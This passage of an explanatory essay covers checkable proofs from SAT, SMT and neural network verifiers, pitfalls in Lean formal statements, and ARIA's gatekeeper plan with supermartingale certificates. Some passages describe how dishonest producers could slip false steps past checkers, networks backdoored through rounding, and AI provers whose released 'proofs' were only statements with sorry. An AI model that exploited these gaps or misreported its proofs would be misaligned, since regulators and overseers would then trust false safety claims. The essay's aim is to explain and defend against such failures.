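Solvers in the Parallel track don't have to prove unsatisfiability. They run many searches at once and exchange learned clauses, so one search's proof may depend on clauses from all the others. The research group SAtRes won the 2026 Parallel track with its solver Mallob. It also entered a version that checked every step as it ran, which SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports performed significantly worse. That version used a different underlying solver, so checking may not explain the whole gap. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) announces the first formally verified checker for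 this kind of parallel solving, which adds less than 20 per cent to the running time of an unverified equivalent.

Contest results without proofs deserve less confidence. In a 2026 contest for a related kind of solver, the organizers could check an "unsatisfiable" answer only by seeing whether a competing solver had found a solution. PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns, "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable."

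### Adding arithmetic

Suppose the plant's engineers want to know whether two pressures, $p$ and $q$, can satisfy $p \geq 8$, $q \geq 3$ and $2p + q \leq 18$ together. A SAT solver can't check this directly because it has no built-in arithmetic. An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combines a SAT solver with specialized programs for arithmetic and other subjects, which are called theories.

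The SAT solver first treats the three conditions as unrelated true-or-false variables and makes them all true. The arithmetic program finds that they cannot all be true together and returns a new clause, called a *theory lemma*, which states that at least one of them is false. Unit propagation then leads to the empty clause.

To certify the lemma, the solver can supply the multipliers 2, 1 and 1. Twice the first condition is $2p \geq 16$. Adding the second gives $2p + q \geq 19$, which contradicts the third. A checker can confirm this using only multiplication and addition. Hitarth, Codel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Extending DRAT to SMT* that a theorem called Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear inequalities over the real numbers contradict each other.

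Multipliers aren't enough for whole numbers. The conditions $x > 0$ and $x < 1$ have real solutions but no whole-number ones, so the proof needs an extra rule for rounding. Functions need a rule that equal inputs give equal outputs, and text, lists and the fixed-length numbers inside computers need further rules. SMT solvers also rewrite a problem extensively before solving it, and a complete proof has to justify every rewriting step. For this reason, the newest proof format of the solver cvc5 has more than 662 rules.

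RAT steps are safe for SAT but can fail for SMT. Hitarth and colleagues give an example in which `p` stands for $x < 0$, `q` for $x \geq 1$ and `r` for $x \geq 2$. The clauses are `not p or q`, `p or r` and `q or not r`, and $x = 2$ satisfies them all. A SAT solver can legitimately add `p` as a RAT step because making `p` and `q` true still satisfies every clause. But no number is both below 0 and at least 1, so adding `p` creates a contradiction. SMT proof formats based on DRAT therefore have to leave out RAT steps.

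### Formats and holes

SMT solvers have no single standard format like DRAT. Three that cvc5 can produce differ mainly in where the rules come from:

| Format | Where the rules come from | Main standalone checker |
|---|---|---|
| LFSC | Rule files written in a general logical language | The LFSC checker |
| Alethe | A fixed list in the format's definition | Carcara |
| Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC) | Definitions in a language called Eunoia | Ethos |

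A slide from the Topos Institute (2023) puts the LFSC checker at about 5,500 lines of code plus 2,000 lines of rules, and Carcara at 12,000 lines. LFSC's rule files are part of the trusted base, because even a correct checker would apply a false rule. Carcara has no formal proof of correctness, but *PICID*, a tool for verifying neural networks, relies on it. *PICID* (2025) argues that Carcara deserves more trust than most such tools because it is mature, uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller.

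CPC follows cvc5's internal reasoning closely, but cvc5's *Proof format* warns that the calculus treats some operations differently from the standard language for SMT problems. For example, it allows mixing whole and real numbers. A reader who assumes the standard meaning could misread what a proof establishes.

Solvers can't yet justify every step they take. A step left without a justification is called a *hole*, much like `sorry` in Lean. If a checker skips holes, a dishonest producer could hide a false step in one, so an outside party needs to know how a checker treats holes before relying on its verdict. In Philipp's format, holes always fail the check, so a proof passes only if its conclusion doesn't depend on any.

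Users can also translate an SMT proof into a proof assistant and have its kernel check the result, so they don't have to trust a separate SMT checker. *Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) does this for Lean. It covers about 200 of cvc5's rules, most of them proved as Lean theorems. It checked 71 per cent of 21,595 cvc5 proofs, while Ethos, which is unverified but supports more rules, checked 98 per cent. Lean-SMT usually took less than ten times as long as the unverified checkers.

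Sometimes the solver fails to write a proof. *crush* (2026) describes a newer Lean tool that proved 241 conditions from program verification by replaying Alethe proofs. Most of its failures, 431 in all, occurred because cvc5 found the formula unsatisfiable but could not produce the proof. For instance, cvc5 cannot produce Alethe proofs for arrays, which are common in programs. The tool proved 693 conditions when it could also rebuild proofs in Lean with guidance from the solver, instead of replaying the solver's steps.

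Detailed proofs also take a lot of time to produce. Hitarth and colleagues found that one of cvc5's existing formats doubled the running time and could increase it as much as 17-fold. Their own format, which extends DRAT with theory lemmas, added less than 10 per cent. It adds less time partly because it doesn't cover the initial rewriting or the conversion into clauses, so someone has to check those stages separately.

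The most complete recent result comes from Philipp, whose agents modified the SMT solver z3 to write certificates. The queries came from Verus, which checks whether Rust programs meet their specifications and accepts a program if z3 returns "unsat" for every query. The agents' checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus needed for 20 pieces of software. Checking took about as long as running Verus overall, but from roughly half as long to seven times as long for individual pieces. Of the 20 pieces, 17 were small examples and the other three were the checkers themselves. The agents had designed the certificate format around this kind of code, so the result doesn't predict how well it would work on other people's programs.

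Unlike the SAT Competition, the annual SMT contest does not yet push solver developers to produce proofs. SMT-COMP (2026) lists five tracks, including one for validating satisfying assignments but none for proofs.

### Bugs in solvers and checkers

Philipp's comparisons with verified checkers and other independent programs found several cases in which a large solver returned "unsatisfiable" for a satisfiable formula. In one, z3 received three conditions on a set $B$ of whole numbers: every member is 0, 1, 2 or 3; the set contains 0; and the union of $B$ with itself has four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three, but z3 returned "unsat". The solvers Boolector, Bitwuzla and clasp gave similar wrong answers on other problems. If the formula had described a dangerous state of a chemical plant, the company would have reported that no such state existed when one did, although a sound checker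 would have rejected any proof of that claim.

Some checkers were also unsound. One, lrat-check, accepted a one-line proof that added the empty clause and gave no hints. The formula was `x or y` and `not x or y`, which is satisfied when `y` is true. Someone had already reported this bug and proposed a fix. Another checker, lrat-trim, accepted a different invalid proof, though its developers had already fixed this in an unreleased version. Philipp's verified checkers rejected all the false proofs. Philipp reported most of the problems to the developers on 18 November 2026, and within three days they had fixed both problems in clasp and two of the three in z3.

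### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of a checker's soundness may not cover the lines that print its verdict. In an early version of Philipp's LRAT checker, someone could swap the "accept" and "reject" exits, and the program would still pass formal verification while printing "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the formal proof to cover the choice of exit, but the few lines that print the message are still assumed correct without proof.

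The checker also has to read the formula correctly. For example, drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads `010` as 8. If a file contains the two clauses `8` and `-010`, drat-trim finds that variable 8 must be both true and false, and accepts a proof consisting only of the empty clause. Most readers would take these clauses to mean that variable 8 is true and variable 10 is false, which is consistent.

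A solver may also misread the problem and produce a valid proof about a different one. Input files for SMT solvers can add a temporary assumption and later withdraw it. Philipp gave the solver Sundance a file that temporarily assumed $x = 1$, withdrew this and then assumed $x = 2$. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, returned "unsat" and supplied a correct proof that $x$ can't be both 1 and 2. A sound checker accepts that proof. To catch the mistake, the checker must itself read the original file and confirm that every assumption in the proof is still in force there.

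A proof of unsatisfiability does not cover the *encoding*, the first step, which translates the real question into clauses. For the Pythagorean triples, the program that generated the clauses was 19 lines long, so people could check it by reading. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues stated that their formal verification of the 200-terabyte proof established the mathematical result only if the encoding was correct. *Happy Ending* included a separate check of the simplifications made to its formula.

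A plant controller needs a far longer encoding, and the most dangerous mistakes are those that make the formula too strict. Suppose the real controller sometimes switches both pumps off for maintenance. Clause 1, which requires at least one pump to run, is then wrong. The remaining three clauses can be satisfied with both pumps off, and the tank overheats. But with clause 1 included, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the same two-step proof as before, which every sound checker will accept.

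The opposite mistake, omitting a rule that the controller follows, is easier to notice. The solver may return a dangerous state that can't occur, and an engineer who looks at it can see which rule is missing. An extra rule produces no such example. A common precaution is to remove the clause that describes the harm and confirm that the rest are satisfiable, since contradictory rules would "prove" any system safe. Clauses 1 to 3 pass this test because they can all be satisfied with both pumps running, so it wouldn't reveal the maintenance problem. The regulator has to generate the clauses from its own description of the plant, or at least read the company's, and compare each rule with what the controller does.

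## Proofs produced by neural network verifiers

An engineer can read a pump controller's rules and compare them with the real machine. If a neural network runs the pumps instead, the controller consists of thousands of numerical weights, and the engineer learns very little from reading them. A *neural network verifier* can still check some of the network's properties. Given the network, a region of possible inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, it determines whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. As with SAT solvers, anyone can check an input the verifier finds, in this case by running the network on it, but a claim that no such input exists needs a proof.

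The oldest benchmark for these tools is ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and picks one of five advisories, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the benchmark's properties, which is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Another common property is *robustness*, which means that small changes to an input, such as slightly brighter pixels in a photograph, don't change the network's answer.

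### One neuron by hand

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. In many networks it then replaces a negative result with zero, a step called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. Take a network with a single neuron, one input $x$ between 0 and 1, and one output $y$:

$$z = 2x - 1, \qquad y = \max(0, z)$$

Suppose that any output of 1.5 or more is forbidden. The verifier assumes that $y \geq 1.5$ and looks for a contradiction. The ReLU has two straight pieces, so the verifier can treat them as separate cases, which is called *case splitting*:

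- **Inactive: $z \leq 0$.** Here $y = 0$, which contradicts $y \geq 1.5$.
- **Active: $z \geq 0$.** Here $y = 2x - 1$. Since $x$ is at most 1, $y$ is at most 1, which also contradicts $y \geq 1.5$.

The active case has a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers like those in SMT proofs. The multipliers are 2 for $x \leq 1$, and 1 each for $y = 2x - 1$ and $y \geq 1.5$:

$$2(1 - x) + (2x - 1 - y) + (y - 1.5) = -0.5$$

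If all three conditions held, no bracket on the left could be negative, so the total couldn't be −0.5.

The whole proof is a small tree. Its root is the original question, and its two branches are the two cases, each ending in a leaf with a contradiction. In a larger network the verifier may have to split on another neuron inside each branch, so the tree can double in size with every neuron. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so splitting on all of them could produce $2^{300}$ leaves, which is more than $10^{90}$. Verifiers therefore split as rarely as they can.

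### Bounds without splitting

One way to avoid a split is *linear relaxation*, which replaces the bent graph of a ReLU with straight lines above and below it. In the example, $z$ lies between −1 and 1. Over that range, the ReLU never rises above the line $(z + 1)/2$, which joins its two end points. Substituting $z = 2x - 1$ turns this into $x$, so $y \leq x$. This bound covers both cases at once, and since $x \leq 1$, the output can't reach 1.5.

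However, the lines are only approximate. At $x = 0.5$ the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to 0.5. Such gaps can build up over many layers until the bound is too loose to prove anything. The verifier α,β-CROWN then divides the input region into smaller boxes, where the lines fit more closely, and tries again. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). For the single neuron, dividing the region at $x = 0.5$ removes the error because the neuron is inactive in one half and active in the other.

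These bounds can have certificates too. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out what a checker has to confirm. Write the linear constraints as $Av \leq b$, where $v$ lists the variables, and the bound to be proved as $g^\top v \leq \beta$. The certificate is a list of multipliers $\lambda$ with

$$\lambda \geq 0, \qquad \lambda^\top A = g^\top, \qquad \lambda^\top b \leq \beta$$

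In the example, the constraints are $y - x \leq 0$ and $x \leq 1$. With multipliers of 1 and 1, they add up to $y \leq 1$. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result. It also needs evidence that the bound $y \leq x$ holds for the ReLU, since a false bound would invalidate the rest of the proof.

### How verifiers go wrong

Verifiers are large programs that usually work in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format has no room for the last digit. Consider this calculation, with $t$ between 0 and 1:

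$$d = (16{,}777{,}216\,t + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216\,t$$

In exact arithmetic $d$ is always 1, but 32-bit arithmetic with the operations in this order gives 0 when $t = 1$. If outputs above 0.5 are forbidden, a verifier that relied on that result could report that this input is safe when it isn't.

Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens, because they usually don't know the right answer to a benchmark question. They can plant a counterexample, so that they know "safe" is the wrong answer. Cordeiro and colleagues describe work by Zombori and others, who built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead uses questions for which researchers know "safe" is right.

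*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules of the field's annual contest. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, but a tool that reports "safe" doesn't have to supply a proof. If two tools disagree, the organizers check the counterexample and let the "safe" answer stand unless the counterexample is valid. A wrong "safe" answer is therefore penalized only if some tool finds an input that refutes it.

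Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Suppose the single neuron's forbidden region starts at 1.00005. Its output never exceeds 1, so "safe" is correct, but a tool might offer $x = 1$ as a counterexample, where the output misses the region by 0.00005. Earlier contests allowed small violations of the constraints, so both answers could in principle count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't be used to penalize a tool that reported "safe".

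### Marabou's proof trees

In 2022, developers of the verifier Marabou added proofs to its "safe" answers. Isac, Barrett and colleagues knew of no other verifier that could do this (*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, 2022). Marabou builds each proof as a tree while it searches. Each inner node records which neuron Marabou split, and each leaf holds either a Farkas certificate or the name of a variable whose upper and lower bounds already conflict.

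A node can also contain lemmas that narrow a variable's range. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. This doesn't follow from the linear equations alone, so the proof cites a rule from a fixed list that the checker knows in advance. The checker works through the tree as follows:

1. It confirms that the root contains the network and property in question.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches cover both the active and the inactive case of a neuron.
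3. It checks that each lemma follows from a permitted rule.
4. At each leaf, it combines the constraints using the stored multipliers and confirms that they contradict each other.

If a checker skipped the second step, a dishonest producer could leave out the branch that contains the dangerous input.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 45 ACAS Xu networks with four properties each, which makes 180 questions. Marabou returned "safe" for 113 of them. The proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, and the checker rejected 77, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. For 97 of the 113 questions, every leaf passed. The researchers then gave the 77 failed leaves to the SMT solver cvc5, which found a contradiction in each in less than 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right even though some of its multipliers were wrong. Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7 per cent to the running time,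 and checking them was usually much quicker than solving the original problem.

Marabou simplified each problem before it began recording these proofs, so they don't cover that step, and a bug in it could have gone unnoticed.

### A checker with exact arithmetic

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could make the same kind of mistake as the verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote another in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. They proved that valid multipliers rule out any solution, that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every possibility, and that Marabou's eight rules for lemmas are correct. They left the soundness proof for the complete checker to future work.

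Exact arithmetic made checking far slower. On 90 proofs about robot navigation, Marabou's checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the program easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

### Smaller proofs and larger networks

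Marabou saves each lemma when it finds it, so its proofs can contain lemmas they don't need. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove these in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Their program traces what each contradiction depends on and discards the rest, as tools for trimming SAT proofs do.

It then looks for contradictions that would still hold with looser limits. In the single-neuron example, the sum was −0.5, and any negative number would have been enough. Suppose the original limit had been $x \leq 1.2$ and a lemma had narrowed it to $x \leq 1$. With the original limit, the sum is $2 \times 1.2 - 1 - 1.5 = -0.1$, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma.

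The best-performing version made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. It added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. Smaller proofs also allowed Marabou to finish more problems. On ACAS Xu, the old version exceeded its 16-gigabyte memory limit on 57 of the 180 problems. When the program only traced dependencies, it never ran out of memory, and the number of "safe" answers rose from 82 to 107.

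The experiments covered every contest benchmark on which proof-producing Marabou scaled reasonably well, along with some others, so they give a fair picture of the sizes it can handle. The times below are averages for Marabou's own checker, before and after removing both unused lemmas and those that the contradictions could spare:

| Benchmark | Neurons with ReLU or similar functions | What the proofs are about | Checking time (seconds) |
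|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 32 | A robot's choices when avoiding obstacles | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| MaxLeaky | 112 | Robustness of a wine classifier | 2.67 → 1.89 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | Robustness of a text classifier to changed words and sentences | 5.89 → 0.96 |
| Cersyve | 65–198 | Networks that certify the safety of control systems | 13.8 → 2.6 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | Collision-avoidance advice | 66.4 → 7.8 |
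| CORA | 1,750 | Robustness of a classifier of handwritten digits | 1,633 → 266 |

The largest network, from CORA, has seven layers of 250 neurons and roughly 570,000 weights, while large language models have billions. Even at the smaller size, Marabou proved the answers to at most 122 of 189 questions within five hours each. Each question covered only one image and one possible wrong digit, so proving that small changes to a single image can't alter the network's answer takes nine questions, one for each wrong digit.

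The properties are also simple linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, and the networks use only piecewise-linear functions, such as ReLU. The 2022 method didn't cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid, which many networks use to produce probabilities.

### Proofs from other verifiers

Verifiers without checkable proofs can handle more kinds of network. α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 contest and supports transformers, the type of network behind language models. Marabou wasn't among the 13 tools listed.

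A verifier that reasons correctly has, in a sense, already found a certificate. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers* classifies tools by the evidence they construct, such as multipliers for a relaxed problem, or a set of boxes covering the input region with a bound for each. But a tool can construct this evidence and then discard it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, is one tool that might be changed to output proofs. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, argued that it already tracked enough of its reasoning to do this with little overhead.

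*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check CROWN-style bounds. It represents a network inside Lean, and Lean code checks bounds from an untrusted outside verifier against that representation. The group, which includes the two leaders of the α,β-CROWN team, tried the approach on robustness and control problems, including some in the contest's formats.

*PICID* also produces proof trees with Farkas certificates, and uses them to learn clauses from each contradiction, much as a SAT solver does.

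### When the deployed network rounds differently

An exact checker protects against rounding errors in the verifier but not in the network itself, because the proof is about an ideal network with unlimited precision and the plant runs a program that rounds.

The calculation of $d$ shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a value of $d$ below 0.5 would shut off both pumps. In exact arithmetic $d$ is always 1, so there is a valid proof that this never happens, and the Imandra checker would be right to accept it. But if the plant's computer uses 32-bit arithmetic and $t$ reaches 1, $d$ comes out as 0 and the pumps stop. A company is unlikely to train such a network by accident, but a dishonest one could build it on purpose. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe a method by Jia and Rinard that searches for such inputs in networks that have already passed verification.

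Knowing that the computer uses 32-bit numbers isn't enough to rule this out, because the result also depends on the order of the operations. ONNX, the standard file format for networks in verification, doesn't specify that order. Graphics processors may add numbers in parallel, and the software that runs a network may use a different algorithm from run to run or merge two layers to save time.

A safety margin can solve the problem if the rounding error is proven to be smaller than the margin. The single neuron's output never exceeds 1, so an error of less than 0.5 couldn't push it to 1.5. The margin for $d$ is also 0.5, but that is too small because the error is 1. Using whole-number weights and arithmetic avoids many of these differences but requires other verification methods. TorchLean can represent 32-bit arithmetic explicitly, but the fast code for graphics processors remains an unverified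 outside component.

The two versions can diverge because of conversion errors as well as rounding. George and colleagues point out that an error in converting a network, such as using a different rule for padding the edges of an image, can result in a valid certificate for the wrong calculation. A regulator therefore needs both the proof and evidence that the verified file and the running program compute the same thing.

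### When the output is a probability

Suppose the company trains a network to estimate the probability of a spill from the valve's test results. A verifier could prove that the estimate stays below 1 per cent for a whole range of results. If the network ends in a sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability, the verifier only has to prove that the sigmoid's input never exceeds −4.6. The sigmoid's output always rises with its input, and an input of −4.6 gives just under 0.01.

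Such a proof describes what the network outputs, but the estimate may still be wrong. A network that accurately learned the earlier calculation with the swapped valve chances would estimate the risk after a late opening at 0.46 per cent instead of about 8 per cent. The verifier could prove that this estimate is below 1 per cent, and every sound checker would accept the proof.

Verifiers can still detect some bad estimates. The 2026 version of the contest's property language can express properties that relate two runs of the same network, so a regulator could ask for a proof that a later opening never lowers the estimated risk. A network that fails this test is suspect, but passing doesn't show that its estimates are accurate, because a network that always outputs 0.5 per cent would also pass.

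A proof that the estimates are accurate would have to use a property that includes the correct probability for every possible input. Someone could write down the formula for that probability when there are two theories about a valve, but nobody can calculate the exact posterior in realistic systems.

Some newer verifiers prove statements about probabilities in systems that involve chance. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, notes that these tools don't yet produce proof certificates, and that checking such certificates would require formal libraries of probability theory.

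## The statement, specification and world model behind a valid proof

When a checker accepts a proof, the outside party learns that one formal statement is true. The producer has usually announced the result in ordinary language, and the announcement can differ from the formal statement, as it did for some of OpenAI's October manuscripts. The checker can't detect the difference because its input contains only the formal statement and the proof.

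### Theorems that prove less than they seem to

*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives an example using the inequality $\sqrt{ab} \leq (a+b)/2$, which holds whenever neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative. Suppose an AI agent writes the Lean version with the conditions `1 ≤ a` and `1 ≤ b` instead of `0 ≤ a` and `0 ≤ b`. The theorem looks right at a glance and the kernel will accept a proof of it, but it doesn't cover $a = 0.5$.

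Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Lean's functions must return a value for every input, and by convention the square root of a negative number is 0, as is any number divided by zero. Suppose a regulator limits how much gas a tank may leak per hour of operation. If a tank leaks before it has operated, its leak rate is the amount leaked divided by zero, which Lean evaluates to 0, so the tank meets the limit.

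A theorem can also be *vacuous*, meaning that nothing meets its conditions. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. The checks produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically confirmed as defects, for example by a counterexample to the statement. The rest are weaker evidence, since automatic checks can raise false alarms. Defects could raise or lower an AI model's score, because a vacuous theorem is easy to prove and a false one should be impossible to prove.

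AI-written proofs do well in audits that check only the proofs. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, 2026) checked all 635 proofs that the developers of two AI provers had released for miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems. None contained `sorry`. All 438 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed the strictest check, as did 186 of the 197 by Kimina-Prover-72B. The other eleven used `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. For a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, the released "proofs" were only the problem statements, each followed by `sorry`.

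The statements did worse. An automatic score for how well each Lean statement matches its English original flagged 15.2 per cent of the DeepSeek test problems. The score measures how similar the two texts are, and no expert read the flagged problems. The 15.2 per cent rate is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate experts found in an earlier study, but two methods can produce similar rates and still flag different problems.

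Progress reports can mislead in a similar way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a public project that looks for faster ways to multiply whole numbers. The project's website marked five of its ten goals as proved, but only three of the five proofs established the full claim. The other two covered only special cases with fixed constants. In a separate session on an open goal, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none was a step in a proof of that goal.

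### Who checks the statement

The comparator tool deals with this problem by having the outside party write the statement, but careful people also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians wrote and reviewed Lean versions of 50 theorems from a leading journal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked them and found mistakes in 11, which the mathematicians fixed before release. In seven other cases the Lean version was fine, but the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false.

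AI models are clearly useful for this work but unreliable as the only judge. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) introduced LeanTrail, a tool that uses a language model to check whether a Lean statement matches a paper's. Mickus and Petkevičius cite its results for two models. When Gemini 3.8 Flash reported that a result had been formalized, it was wrong 17.9 per cent of the time because the Lean statement was weaker. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4 per cent of the results that had been formalized. *M2F* (2026), which describes a system for translating textbooks into Lean, makes human reading the only final test because an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the statement.

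Confirming that a formal statement matches the intended claim is harder when fewer people know the claim. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) suggested writing formal versions of open problems in advance, so that everyone tries to prove the same statement. Timothy Chow replied that this is more manageable for famous conjectures, though still not easy. He thought the average referee would struggle to confirm the match for a theorem in an ordinary preprint, even with a cooperative author. A safety claim about one company's plant is closer to the preprint theorem, since hardly anyone will have read it before.

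### From a theorem to a safety guarantee

A claim that a plant is safe also needs formal descriptions of the plant and of harm, which Dalrymple and colleagues call the world model and the specification. The third component of their framework is a *verifier*, which produces a guarantee that the AI system meets the specification within the world model, preferably with a certificate that others can audit. The specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and overstate the dangers where it can't be exact.

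Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | A low level | A middle level | A high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification | A pool of human judges | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete account of what humans want in every context |
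| Verifier | Ad hoc testing | Estimates that converge given unlimited computation | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

A mistake in the specification can make a valid proof worthless. If the specification requires only that a tank never bursts, a controller could meet it by venting toxic gas whenever the pressure rises. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that simple stand-ins for harm tend to fail this way once an AI system optimizes for them. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system where possible. For a self-driving car, for instance, a collision is easier to define than correct recognition of every object.

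The British research agency ARIA set up a programme to build such a system. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within proven limits:

1. AI models help human experts write a world model and a specification, and teams of people audit the world model.
2. AI models search for a proof that the controller keeps the risk below the limit, and a formally verified checker confirms it.
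3. If verification fails during operation, a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees takes over.

One proposed specification limits the probability that someone suffers harm that they would have avoided if the AI system had done nothing.

### A certificate for a small probability

Some limits on probability have certificates that a checker can confirm with ordinary arithmetic. One type that Dalrymple lists uses a *supermartingale*, a quantity that never rises on average. The producer supplies a function $V$ that gives a number to each state of the system, and the checker confirms three conditions:

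- $V$ is never negative.
- $V$ is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- From any state in which the system is still running, the average value of $V$ after the next step is no higher than its current value.

The probability that the system ever reaches a harmful state is then at most the value of $V$ at the start. To see why, treat the system as frozen once it reaches harm, and write $X_t$ for its state after $t$ steps:

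$$P(\text{harm by step } t) \;\leq\; E[V(X_t)] \;\leq\; V(X_0)$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the average value of $V$ never rises. The left-hand one holds because $V$ is at least 1 in every case that ended in harm and can't be negative in the others. Since this is true for every $t$, it limits the probability that harm ever occurs. $V$ is like the money held by a gambler who can't go into debt and whose bets are never favourable on average. A gambler who starts with a penny has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching a pound.

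Suppose the pressure in a tank starts at level 2. Each minute it rises by one level with probability 1/4 and falls by one with probability 3/4. At level 0 the pump shuts down safely, and at level 10 the tank bursts. The company supplies this function:

$$V(x) = 3^{\,x-10}$$

It is never negative, and $V(10) = 3^0 = 1$, so the first two conditions hold. When the pressure rises, $V$ triples, and when the pressure falls, $V$ drops to a third. The average after one step is

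$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 3V(x) + \tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}V(x) = V(x),$$

so the third condition holds too. The chance of a burst is therefore at most $V(2) = 3^{-8} = 1/6561$, or about 0.00015. The exact figure is 1/7381, so the certificate is slightly cautious. The regulator doesn't have to simulate a single run.

Real systems have too many states to check one by one. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's updated plan, Ammann expects AI models to train neural networks as certificates where nobody could write a formula. The checker must then prove that the third condition holds in every state, which again requires a neural network verifier. Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham leads an active project, listed on ARIA's *Funded projects* page, on supermartingale certificates for specifications about the order and timing of events.

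### When the model has the wrong number

Suppose the real probability of a rise is 0.3. The true chance of a burst is then about 0.0009, six times the certified limit. If the company's file contained 0.3, $V$ would rise by 13 per cent per step on average, and the checker would reject the certificate. But the file contains 1/4, so the proof is still valid for the tank the file describes, which differs from the real one.

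The company can protect itself with a more cautious world model, one that allows any probability of a rise up to 0.3, even if the probability changes from minute to minute. The function $(7/3)^{x-10}$ meets all three conditions under this model, but it gives a weaker limit of about 0.00114.

| Real probability of a rise | True chance of a burst | Within the limit of 0.00015? | Within the limit of 0.00114? |
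|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00014 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.00093 | No | Yes |
| 0.35 | 0.0050 | No | No |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | No | No |

Adding caution alone can't make a model safe. A model that allowed every probability up to 0.5 could never support a limit below 20 per cent on the chance of a tank bursting, and no regulator would accept a limit that high.

Doubt about the model can also matter far more than the certified number. If the regulator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, and knows nothing about the risk in that case, it can conclude only that the chance of a burst is below about 1.02 per cent, more than sixty times the certified figure. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar rule for systems that run for many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a specification proved within the model holds in reality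 with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a thousand steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is only about 37 per cent. Their framework also allows a distribution over world models, such as a Bayesian posterior.

Both versions of the ARIA plan include monitoring, which compares the model with incoming data. In 1,000 minutes of operation, the tank would have about 300 rises where the model predicts 250, too large a gap to be chance. But a run lasts about five minutes on average, so collecting that much data would take about 200 runs, and the tank would have about a one in six chance of bursting at some point during them. If anyone has kept records from similar tanks, we could use those to find the error without that risk.

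### The dispute over open environments

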